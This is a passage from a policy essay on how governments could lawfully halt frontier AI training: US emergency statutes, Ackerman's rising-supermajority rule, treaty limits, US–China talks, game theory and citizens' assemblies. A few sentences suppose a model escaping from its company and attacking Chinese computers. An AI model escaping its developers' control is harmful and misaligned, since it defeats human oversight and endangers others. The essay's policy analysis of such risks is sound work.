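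The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, thought that no set of safeguards could settle the matter, because no law can describe every emergency in advance. Somebody has to decide when the ordinary rules stop applying, and in 1922 he wrote that whoever decides on this exception is the sovereign. He thought liberal democracies were weak because they had nobody to make this decision. Mittiga answers that nearly every government today has explicit emergency provisions. The decision can also be shared, as it was in Rome among the Senate, the consuls and the dictator.

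An earlier distinction of Schmitt's is more useful for AI. In 1921 he contrasted a dictator who suspends a constitution to save it with one who uses the crisis to create a new one. A president who stops AI training for two months is taking an interim measure, but he would be imposing a permanent settlement if he used that time to decide who will own superintelligence.

### Borrowed powers

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, lets a government suspend some rights in a proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and must tell the treaty's other parties which rights it has suspended and why. It may never suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, or freedom of thought. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not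 ratified it.

A halt to training would raise few issues under the Covenant, which does not protect companies or their property. Article 4 would matter if the government locked up engineers without trial or read everyone's messages to find secret training runs.

American law has no emergency power designed for AI, so a president would have to use one written for other purposes. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency, which makes available more than a hundred powers in other statutes. The Act falls well short of Roman standards, because the president both declares the emergency and holds the power. A declaration lapses after a year, but the president can renew it indefinitely, and presidents were still renewing Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran forty-five years later. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution,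 as Donald Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border.

A declaration lets a president use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, among other statutes. The act covers threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, and dealings in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to stop American firms from renting computing power to a foreign laboratory. It is poorly suited to an American company training its own model in Texas on its own chips, although government lawyers might point to the company's foreign shareholders.

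The Supreme Court has also become less likely to read that Act generously. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to impose tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the Act did not authorize them. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the majority distinguished the power to regulate imports, which the Act gives the president, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives Congress. A ban is closer to the Act's wording than a tariff, because the Act mentions prohibiting transactions, but the president would still have to show a foreign connection.

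The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials. Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. Amodei said in February 2026 that defense officials had threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its limits on military work. The Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. A president could try to assign a company's chips to other work, but a judge might see that as a seizure like Harry Truman's of the steel mills during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman could not seize the mills without authority from Congress.

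British ministers have a power better suited to an acute AI crisis, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations against a threat of serious damage to human welfare. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers may make new ones. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission have a general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn, but this power covers products on the market, not training.

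Recent American proposals would create standing powers instead of emergency ones. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep companies from deploying advanced AI until they had taken part in federal testing. In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block a model if independent testing showed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research, with protections against political favouritism. A standing power with stated grounds is safer than an emergency power because the government can use it without suspending the normal rules. But the model in the scenario is still in training, so a power over deployment might come too late. Amodei's later proposal, which would also let an agency block training, comes closer to what the president needs.

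### Sanders's declaration

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech did not authorise any action, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed, and Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

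Even if Trump repeated Sanders's words in a formal proclamation, he would gain only the borrowed powers, none of which clearly allows him to stop AI training in the United States. Sanders used the language of emergency to ask Congress to pass a law supplying that authority, which is nearly the opposite of what Schmitt had in mind.

Sanders' bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). An emergency could justify passing the pause quickly because it is an interim measure, but the permanent ban would be part of a settlement. Sanders defended his position by saying that he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). That is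 a good reason to stop while people find out more, but a weaker reason to decide now what they may do in fifty years.

Sanders also cited the November midterms, in which voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, as "an unmistakable message". Like the state governors' moratoriums on data centres, those measures did not address superintelligence. But Democrats won both chambers, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. If Congress passes it, the president can still veto it.

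### Where AI strains the safeguards

Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei argues that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree, but he accepts that governments often have good reasons to be slow.

Legislatures can also act quickly. In September 2001 both houses of Congress authorised military force within three days of the attacks on New York and Washington. Legislators are usually slow because they disagree, and an alarming test result may not end disagreement the way a visible attack does. The need for speed supports letting a president act alone for the few days before Congress can meet, but not for a year. Haste also has drawbacks, since presidents kept using the 2001 authorisation for two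 decades, including against groups that did not exist when Congress passed it.

Some AI accidents might be over within hours, before even a president could respond. Stock exchanges handle a similar problem by deciding in advance when to stop trading. When the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, American exchanges normally halt trading for fifteen minutes without anyone having to declare an emergency. A law could likewise require data-centre operators to stop a training run as soon as it failed certain tests. This would keep the spirit of the Roman rule against self-appointment, because the people who wrote the trigger would gain no power when it went off.

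Secrecy is harder to deal with. Ackerman would give opposition parties the majority of seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, and immediate access to all of the executive's documents. But in an AI crisis, the important documents may exist only at the company that ran the tests. That company might hide a danger to avoid a halt, or exaggerate a rival's problem to cause one. The committees would therefore need staff who could understand test results and the power to demand them from companies.

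The danger may also have no clear end. Ackerman objects to treating the struggle against terrorism as a war for this reason. Wars between states end with a surrender or a treaty, but nobody can tell when the last terrorist group has gone. Similarly, once one laboratory has discovered a dangerous training method, others can rediscover it, and better chips will make that cheaper each year. An order that lasts "until AI is safe" might last indefinitely. It needs an ending that people can observe, such as a set date or confirmation from outside testers that developers have fixed a particular fault.

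AI could also help an official keep emergency powers. A halt on AI training that exempted the government's own project would soon leave the president with the most capable AI in the country, so the halt should apply to the government's training runs as well as the companies'.

### How often emergencies damage democracy

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 to test whether emergencies endanger democracy. They combined records of declared emergencies with expert-based ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute. After allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality, they found that democracies were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The later version of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75%.

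*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), which summarizes its authors' own research, reports 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. When a serious decline coincided with a state of emergency, democracy collapsed 86% of the time. Its main example is Turkey, where President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups.

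The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5%, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline. The figure does not show that emergencies cause the decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy is more likely to declare an emergency, and a coup or civil war can produce both the emergency and the decline.

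The cause of the emergency may matter as well, but nobody has data on AI emergencies, and the evidence on natural disasters conflicts. IGCC's *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test* finds that repeated disasters can cause democratic backsliding, especially in weak states, and attributes this mainly to emergency measures that governments find hard to reverse. Other researchers find that democracy tends to improve slightly after disasters.

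An order to halt training differs from most of the emergencies in these studies because it affects a few companies and their customers, whereas Erdoğan's decrees gave him power over journalists, judges and political opponents. The greater danger is that declaring a national emergency to impose the halt would also give the president a hundred other powers. This favours a narrow statute that allows only the halt. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India used emergency measures and then a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. Machiavelli's safeguard was meant to prevent governments from combining temporary powers with lasting change in this way.

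### Safety before procedure

Mittiga offers the best argument for accepting these risks. He thinks a government must keep its people safe, now and in future, to have any legitimacy, and calls this "foundational legitimacy". Normally the government must also use its power in ways that people find acceptable, which today means respecting democracy and individual rights. He calls this legitimacy "contingent" because standards have varied between societies and periods. A government can usually meet both demands, but when it cannot, Mittiga puts safety first, since people cannot vote or exercise rights in a society that has collapsed. He points out that democracies already do this, as when they restricted movement and delayed elections during the COVID-19 pandemic.

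He argues that the measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the crisis requires. The government must also not be the source of the danger, so he thinks Chile's government acted illegitimately in 2019, when it used martial law against protests that its own police violence had inflamed. Within these limits, he thinks climate change might justify censoring climate denial, disqualifying some candidates for office and overturning referendums that rejected carbon taxes. He presents this as a warning to act before such measures become necessary, not as an endorsement of them.

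A training halt is milder than any of these. It would stop a few projects to avert a possible catastrophe, without requiring censorship or cancelled elections. But Mittiga's argument applies only when democracy obstructs safety. He can cite voters who defeated carbon taxes, whereas most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. A president who bypassed Congress to stop AI would be getting around legislators and companies, not a reckless public. An official could also use the argument to speed AI up, by claiming that China was about to build superintelligence and that national safety required suspending the safety laws.

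Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace reject altogether the use of authoritarian emergency powers to address climate change. One of their main claims, according to Mittiga's *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), is that such powers are inherently dangerous. ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* replies that Western countries have failed on climate because they are not democratic enough. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) agrees with Lazar and Wallace that authoritarianism is not the answer, but doubts that the type of regime is the main constraint, because fossil-fuel interests can capture policy in democracies and autocracies alike. This risk of capture weakens the hope that an emergency executive would stand up to AI companies, since they would have to lobby only one office instead of 535 members of Congress.

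There is also some evidence that strong emergency powers do not make people safer. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, report that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. They find that more people die in natural disasters of the same severity when these provisions give the executive more advantages, and that human rights suffer more when an emergency is easier to declare. They did not expect the result on deaths, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries with strong executives may differ in other ways that raise death tolls, so the finding does not refute Mittiga, but anyone relying on his argument has to show that the extra power would reduce the danger.

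### A halt under Ackerman's rule

Ackerman would let an emergency continue only with growing support in the legislature. The executive may act alone for a week if the legislature is sitting, or for two weeks at most if it is not. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each later extension lasts two months. The first of these needs 60% of the legislature, the second 70%, and all others 80%. He accepts that the United States will not amend its constitution to include this, but thinks Congress could pass much of it as an ordinary statute.

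Suppose Congress had passed such a statute for AI, and the president ordered all large training runs to stop on Monday 1 March 2027. The table's assumptions are that both chambers must approve each extension, the first extension lasts two months, every member votes and the vice-president breaks no ties.

| The halt lapses unless Congress votes by | Support needed | Votes needed (House, Senate) | Votes that can end it in either chamber (House, Senate) |
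|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2027 | Majority | 218, 51 | 218, 50 |
| 8 May 2027 | 60% | 261, 60 | 175, 41 |
| 8 July 2027 | 70% | 305, 70 | 131, 31 |
| 8 September 2027, then every two months | 80% | 348, 80 | 88, 21 |

A one-month halt, such as the one MacAskill proposes, would need only the vote in March. A year-long halt would need six votes, three of which would require an 80% majority. The president would know from the start that he would need his opponents' support by the summer, which would give him a reason to keep the order narrow. The opposition, which Ackerman defines as the party that does not hold the presidency, would also have the majority on the oversight committees. In 2027 this would be the Democrats, even though they control Congress.

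From September, 21 senators could end the halt, so an AI company would need to persuade far fewer politicians than to defeat an ordinary bill. The eleven smallest states have 22 senators and about 3% of the American population. Ackerman chose these numbers for terrorism, where the government detains people without normal evidence, each extra month does them more harm, and an attack is unlikely to destroy the state. A training halt detains nobody, and lifting it too early might kill everyone. Both differences favor a gentler rise, perhaps one that stops at 60%.

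Congress could also replace the order with a law. If the Senate keeps its filibuster rule, an ordinary statute needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. From July, passing a statute would be easier than extending the emergency, so supporters of a longer halt would have about four months to turn it into a statute. That seems good, because a statute would have a better claim to a democratic mandate than a president's order. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) attacked Ackerman's approach amid what it described as talk of "leaving the Constitution behind" in times of peril. Turning the halt into a statute would largely avoid that complaint.

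Ackerman also wanted to stop a president from declaring the same emergency again. After an emergency lapses, the support needed for a new one falls as gradually as it rose. If the halt ended on 8 September 2027 because only 79 senators supported it, a new one would need 80% until November, and a simple majority would not be enough until March 2028. This would restrain a president who wanted to prolong a crisis, but it would also hinder the response if another company's model escaped in October. Congress could let the threshold return to a simple majority after a new incident, provided that someone independent confirmed it. Whoever certified incidents would then hold much of the power that Schmitt attributed to the sovereign, so the president should not be able to appoint or dismiss them alone, and AI companies should not pay them.

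## How countries and people could be represented between borders

Even a halt supported by four-fifths of Congress would bind only people and companies under American jurisdiction. A laboratory in Shenzhen or Paris could carry on training. To stop it lawfully, the United States would need other governments to agree, and international law limits what their agreement can do.

### What a treaty can bind

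A state's obligations to other states come mainly from its own consent. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents. If only the United States and China signed a treaty halting frontier training, a French company could keep training without France violating the treaty.

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva, and nearly every country eventually joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, so the treaty did not bind them and they did not violate it by acquiring nuclear weapons.

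The leading powers have one lawful way to bind states that refuse. Every country that joins the United Nations agrees to carry out the Security Council's decisions. In 2004 the Council used this power to order all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could make a US–China agreement on AI binding on all states if nine of its fifteen members voted for it and Britain, France and Russia did not veto it.

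Powerful countries could also pressure others into signing. A treaty is void if a state joins it under an unlawful threat of force, but the conference that wrote the Vienna Convention declined to extend this rule to economic pressure, which it only condemned in a separate declaration. If the United States told a small country to sign or lose its supply of AI chips, the signature would probably be valid, though it would hardly count as actual consent.

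Many of the governments that signed would also be autocracies. The Varieties of Democracy Institute estimated in 2025 that 72% of the world's population lives in autocracies.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that the consent of states is too weak a test of legitimacy, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little choice but to agree. They considered full global democracy too strong a test, because the world lacks the institutions for it and would have to go without international bodies until those institutions were built. They proposed a three-part standard between the two.

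First, democratic states must consent to the institution and keep consenting. Second, the institution must not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, it must bring benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and it must not habitually break its own rules or betray its stated goals. Third, it must be open enough for outsiders to find out what it does and to challenge its performance, its aims and whom it answers to.

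The United States and China could set up a joint office to license large training runs worldwide. The office might bring benefits if nothing else could stop a race. But no democracy other than the United States would have consented to it, and two governments that treat AI as a military secret would be reluctant to explain their reasons to outsiders. By this standard, the office could gain legitimacy over time by letting other democracies join and publishing its decisions.

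The first part of the standard gives people who live under dictatorships no say, because it counts only the consent of democracies. Buchanan and Keohane relied on campaigners, journalists and other outside groups to raise interests that governments ignore. Such groups can expose abuses, but the people they speak for did not choose them either.

### Four designs

The main proposals for international control of AI would give power to two governments, a coalition of democracies, all states, or a body of ordinary people chosen by lottery.

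| Design | Who is heard | Who can block it | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China bargain | Two governments, one of them elected | Either government | Weeks, once both leaders want it |
| Coalition of democracies | Governments that answer to at most 28% of humanity | Usually any member, though the others can go ahead without it | Months |
| Universal body of states | Nearly every government, elected or not | Any state can stay out of a treaty, and any of five can veto a Security Council order | Years for a treaty, days for the Security Council if the five agree |
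| Assembly picked by lot | A sample of everyone, if governments let organisers recruit | No single member, but any government can ignore the result | Several months |

A bargain between the two leading powers includes only about a fifth of humanity, but it covers most of the laboratories that could cause a catastrophe. It would therefore work better as an interim measure than as a lasting settlement. The coalition that Forethought tentatively favours has a better mandate from its own voters, but it cannot stop China.

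A universal treaty can be very slow. Governments began negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973 and finished the text in 1982, but it did not enter into force until 1994, and the United States has still not joined. If AI can go from amusing to dangerous in a few years, as Amodei argues, a treaty that took this long would come too late to prevent the danger. It might still come in time to decide who controls the technology afterwards, if an earlier halt had left that question open.

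### One proposal, three ways of counting

Members of a universal body would also have to agree on how to count votes. Suppose they vote on an eighteen-month halt to large training runs, with inspections. The votes below are invented. The population figures are approximate, and the shares of the world's AI computing power are round guesses, except for Europe's 5%, which Landemore cites in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

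| Voters | States | People (billions) | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: European Union members | 27 | 0.45 | 5% |
| For: other states | 120 | 3.10 | 6% |
| Against: United States | 1 | 0.35 | 70% |
| Against: China | 1 | 1.41 | 15% |
| Against: India | 1 | 1.46 | 1% |
| Against: other states | 43 | 1.43 | 3% |
| Share in favour | 76% | 43% | 11% |

The halt passes easily if each state has one vote, but it fails if votes are weighted by population and fails badly if they are weighted by computing power. If India switched to supporting it, the halt would also pass when weighted by population, with 61% in favour. If the United States switched instead, support weighted by population would still fall short, at 48%, but support weighted by computing power would rise to 81%.

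Each rule for allocating votes has a defect. If every state has one vote, the 97 smallest members of the UN form a majority of its 193 states with less than 4% of the world's people. Weighting votes by population gives the governments of China and India over a third of them, and China's people cannot choose their government. Weighting by computing power would leave every country except the United States with no real influence, and a country could gain votes by building the data centres that the body was supposed to restrain.

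That last rule has a precedent in the International Monetary Fund, where voting power roughly follows the size of members' economies. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. Powerful states join such bodies partly because they can't be outvoted.

A compromise is to require two majorities. The Council of the European Union normally needs 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. By that rule the halt fails, even after India's change of mind, when its supporters represent 61% of the population. But if laboratories instead needed the body's permission to train, and the governments that originally opposed the halt voted for permission, they would have 57% of the population and only 24% of the states, so permission would fail too. Training would therefore continue if the vote were on a halt and stop if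 it were on permission, although no government had changed its view.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

In September 2026, China and the United States held their first AI dialogue of the year as part of their trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the dialogue with President Trump's public remarks at the time, which dismissed talk of a slowdown.

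After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments published short statements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue. Both governments promised another exchange by or in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs and described China's one-page statement as light on details.

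A channel for reporting AI incidents is useful even between rivals. If a model escaped from an American company and began attacking Chinese computers, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted either side to be able to send such warnings. But two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

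It is less clear what the leaders agreed at the second meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only Xi as calling for both countries to keep AI under human control. It mentions no agreement on military AI, though it does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

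Both men may have said what Bessent reported, but the understanding was oral and only one side has described it, so other countries have nothing to examine and neither party has much to hold the other to. When Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House at least put it in writing. Nothing the two governments published in 2026 limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

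### The United Nations, China's proposal and the summits

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI by consensus in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with at most two from any country. They review existing research on AI's opportunities and risks and publish a yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. Military AI is outside their mandate.

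The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. If votes had been weighted by computing power, the United States could have defeated the appointments on its own. The defeat had little effect on the United States, because the panel cannot order anyone to do anything.

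The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for all UN member states, in which companies, researchers and campaigners also take part. The General Assembly scheduled the first one for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Its co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. The Dialogue lets nearly every government state its views, and poorer countries use it to press for access to AI, but it has no power to approve or stop a project.

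In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. It could meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard despite having a powerful founder, since the United States took a leading part in founding the UN. But democracies would need to join and stay, and critics would need to be free to investigate it from Shanghai.

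Governments also meet at a series of AI summits, whose hosts decide whom to invite. They seem more willing to sign a joint text when it commits them to little. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including both the United States and China, recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris in 2025. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced a text mostly about spreading AI's benefits through voluntary cooperation, which received more than eighty endorsements, again including those of the United States and China.

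### The stag hunt

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that an assembly of ordinary people could do something these bodies cannot. The paper was published eleven days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Altman and Musk had quickly agreed with Amodei, yet the race continued.

Landemore and Tang explain this by describing a race between companies within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against regulation, because they say slowing down would let China win. If the countries stopped racing, the companies would lose that excuse.

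Landemore and Tang compare AI races to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. A hunter prefers to stay if he trusts the others, and leaves only if he fears that somebody else will. The stag stands for AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare for a temporary lead. Many people instead think of such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

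Numbers make the difference clearer. Let a country score 10 if both countries slow down, 4 if both race, 6 if it races alone and 0 if it slows down alone. If p is the chance that its rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 6p + 4(1 − p). Slowing down is better when

10p > 4 + 2p,

which is true when p is above one half. A country that gives its rival a 30% chance of keeping to the deal will race, and the same country will slow down if reliable information raises that to 80%.

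The result depends on the score a country gets for racing alone. If it were 12 instead of 6, racing would be worth 4 + 8p, which is more than 10p for every possible p, and no amount of trust would help. Trump seems to see it this way. In September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead is worth little if it may ruin the leader too. They may well be right, but someone would first have to convince Trump that winning is dangerous, and a report that China is keeping its promises would not do that.

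The inner race, between laboratories, is harder to stop because it has more participants. If eight laboratories must all slow down, and each gives every other one an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that the other seven all comply is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. With the original scores, each laboratory would race, even though all of them preferred a joint slowdown and none planned to cheat.

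### A witness that rivals could believe

Landemore and Tang conclude that the hunters need assurance rather than a world government to coerce them. Assurance requires a way to verify what each party is doing and a witness all parties find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could do the verifying. But the companies would engage those evaluators and define the risk levels they test against, so a rival company would have reason to doubt the evaluators' reports, and a rival government would have even more.

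Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. It could plausibly serve as the missing independent witness by taking over the choices that make company-appointed evaluators suspect. Its members could appoint the evaluators and question them in public, decide what level of danger should trigger a halt, and vote on whether each laboratory had kept to the agreed pace. They would not need to understand the models, much as jurors can judge a murder case without knowing how to run a DNA test. The Chinese government could not dismiss the verdict as American, because the US government would not have chosen the assembly's members.

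The verdict should be public as well as accurate, because each side has to know that the other is reassured. If China's inspectors privately confirm that American laboratories have slowed down, but the United States does not know that China believes it, the United States may still expect China to race and so race first. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Tang spoke of the need for "undeniable common knowledge" before a country can act against harmful AI, and a public verdict would help create it.

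However, rival powers have usually preferred to inspect each other directly. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's bases. Intelligence officers who distrust a foreign government are unlikely to be reassured by the judgment of randomly selected members of the public. The nearest precedent for a neutral witness, the International Atomic Energy Agency, uses professional inspectors. An assembly would probably do more to reassure people in countries outside the AI race, who have no spies or satellites of their own and would otherwise have to trust the countries in it.

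### What assemblies have managed so far

Assemblies picked by lot are fairly common within countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counted close to 600 cases in which a random sample of citizens studied an issue and made recommendations (cited in Landemore, 2023).

Taiwan has used a citizens' assembly to make policy on AI. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do about fraudulent advertisements made with deepfakes. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery chose 447 who matched the population's demographics. Audrey Tang, one of the organisers, says they met in groups of about ten, and each person had to convince the rest of the group before an idea could go forward. According to Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, 85% of them agreed on measures that included making platforms liable for losses from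 such advertisements, and the legislature passed a law with support from several parties. The result is impressive, but this account comes from an organiser, and agreement may have been easier to reach because few people want to protect scammers.

Larger assemblies have deliberated across borders. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, written by a supporter of such assemblies, reports that there have been ten European Citizens' Panels, with about 2,000 randomly selected people in total. According to Landemore, Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups.

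The closest precedent for a worldwide body is the Global Assembly of 2021. The civil society organisations that ran it randomly selected 100 places, giving densely populated ones a higher chance. Local groups recruited candidates in each place, and a second lottery picked one person from each. The members deliberated online for 68 hours, in many languages, and issued a declaration on the climate crisis around the time of the UN conference in Glasgow. So a global assembly can meet and agree on a text within a few months. The negotiators in Glasgow had no duty to respond, and the declaration had little visible effect on them.

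A hundred people is also a small sample. Suppose 55% of humanity would favour a halt after hearing the arguments. A random assembly of 100 would have a majority for the halt about 82% of the time, and an assembly of 1,000 about 99.9%. Of those 1,000, about 178 would be Indian, 172 Chinese and 43 American. These figures assume that people accept the invitation at random, which they do not. In Taiwan, at most a few per cent of those who received a message can have volunteered. Organisers can match volunteers to the population by age or region more easily than by how much they already care about the issue.

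Even a perfect sample of the world's population would leave nearly everyone out. Tang has acknowledged this about a global sample of 10,000 people, and wants other ways for those not invited to take part. *AI and Democratic Publics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to the focus on temporary assemblies and argues for strengthening the lasting publics through which citizens organise and put pressure on those in power. A union or a party can punish a government for ignoring it, unlike an assembly that disbands after three months.

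### Enforcement, capture and closed countries

In the August before the joint essay, Landemore published a plan for consulting the world in three stages. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online. Finally, countries would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the text. Each stage would be slower and more careful than the last, so the world would have at least a draft if time ran out.

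Landemore accepts that no court could enforce the constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained weight over decades because governments and campaigners invoked it, though she admits that many signatories violate it every day. She also says that a country that refused to take part could lose access to shared safety research or to chips. That threat would worry Brazil more than the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The constitution might also take decades to gain similar weight, while its first stage exists because there may be only months to act.

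The influence of national citizens' assemblies depends heavily on the body that receives their recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016–17 recommended legalising abortion, the government put the question to a referendum, and 66% voted yes. French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021, the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

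An assembly without power may still be worth capturing if people trust its verdict. Whoever sets the agenda, picks the expert witnesses and writes the briefing papers can influence the result without interfering with the lottery. In the first stage of Landemore's plan, the companies would control nearly all of this. She cites a study by *The Economist* of 25 leading models, in which many had more extreme values than the average respondent in any of 88 countries. She suggests making several models debate each other, but these models come from a few companies with similar interests. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions are not yet able to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

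The plan therefore fits poorly with the joint essay's demand for independence from the laboratories. Landemore hopes that having the UN convene the final assembly would keep the companies from owning the process. It would be cleaner to keep them out of any stage that judges their conduct. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, sensibly points out that favouring assemblies in general does not settle which questions to give them. Using a chatbot to ask people what they hope AI will do for them is fairly harmless, but it is risky to let the chatbot's maker summarise the evidence on whether the maker broke an agreement.

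A consultation through chatbots would also leave out the people whose inclusion matters most for the stag hunt. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, where 17% of humanity lives. Landemore answers the general objection about exclusion by noting that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected this. But women won the vote from governments that already ruled them and could grant it. People left out of a global consultation would have no government with the power to include them.

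An assembly picked by lot would have a great advantage over any body of states, because it could include Chinese citizens without asking their government to speak for them. It would still need the Chinese government's permission to recruit them. If that government refused, it would have little reason to believe the assembly's verdict. The US government would also have little reason to believe it if China insisted on approving the Chinese members. Even if the lottery were free of government interference, a member from Shenzhen would have to talk for weeks in a group of ten before casting a secret ballot, and the police could ask her afterwards what she had said.

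## What the Global South asks for

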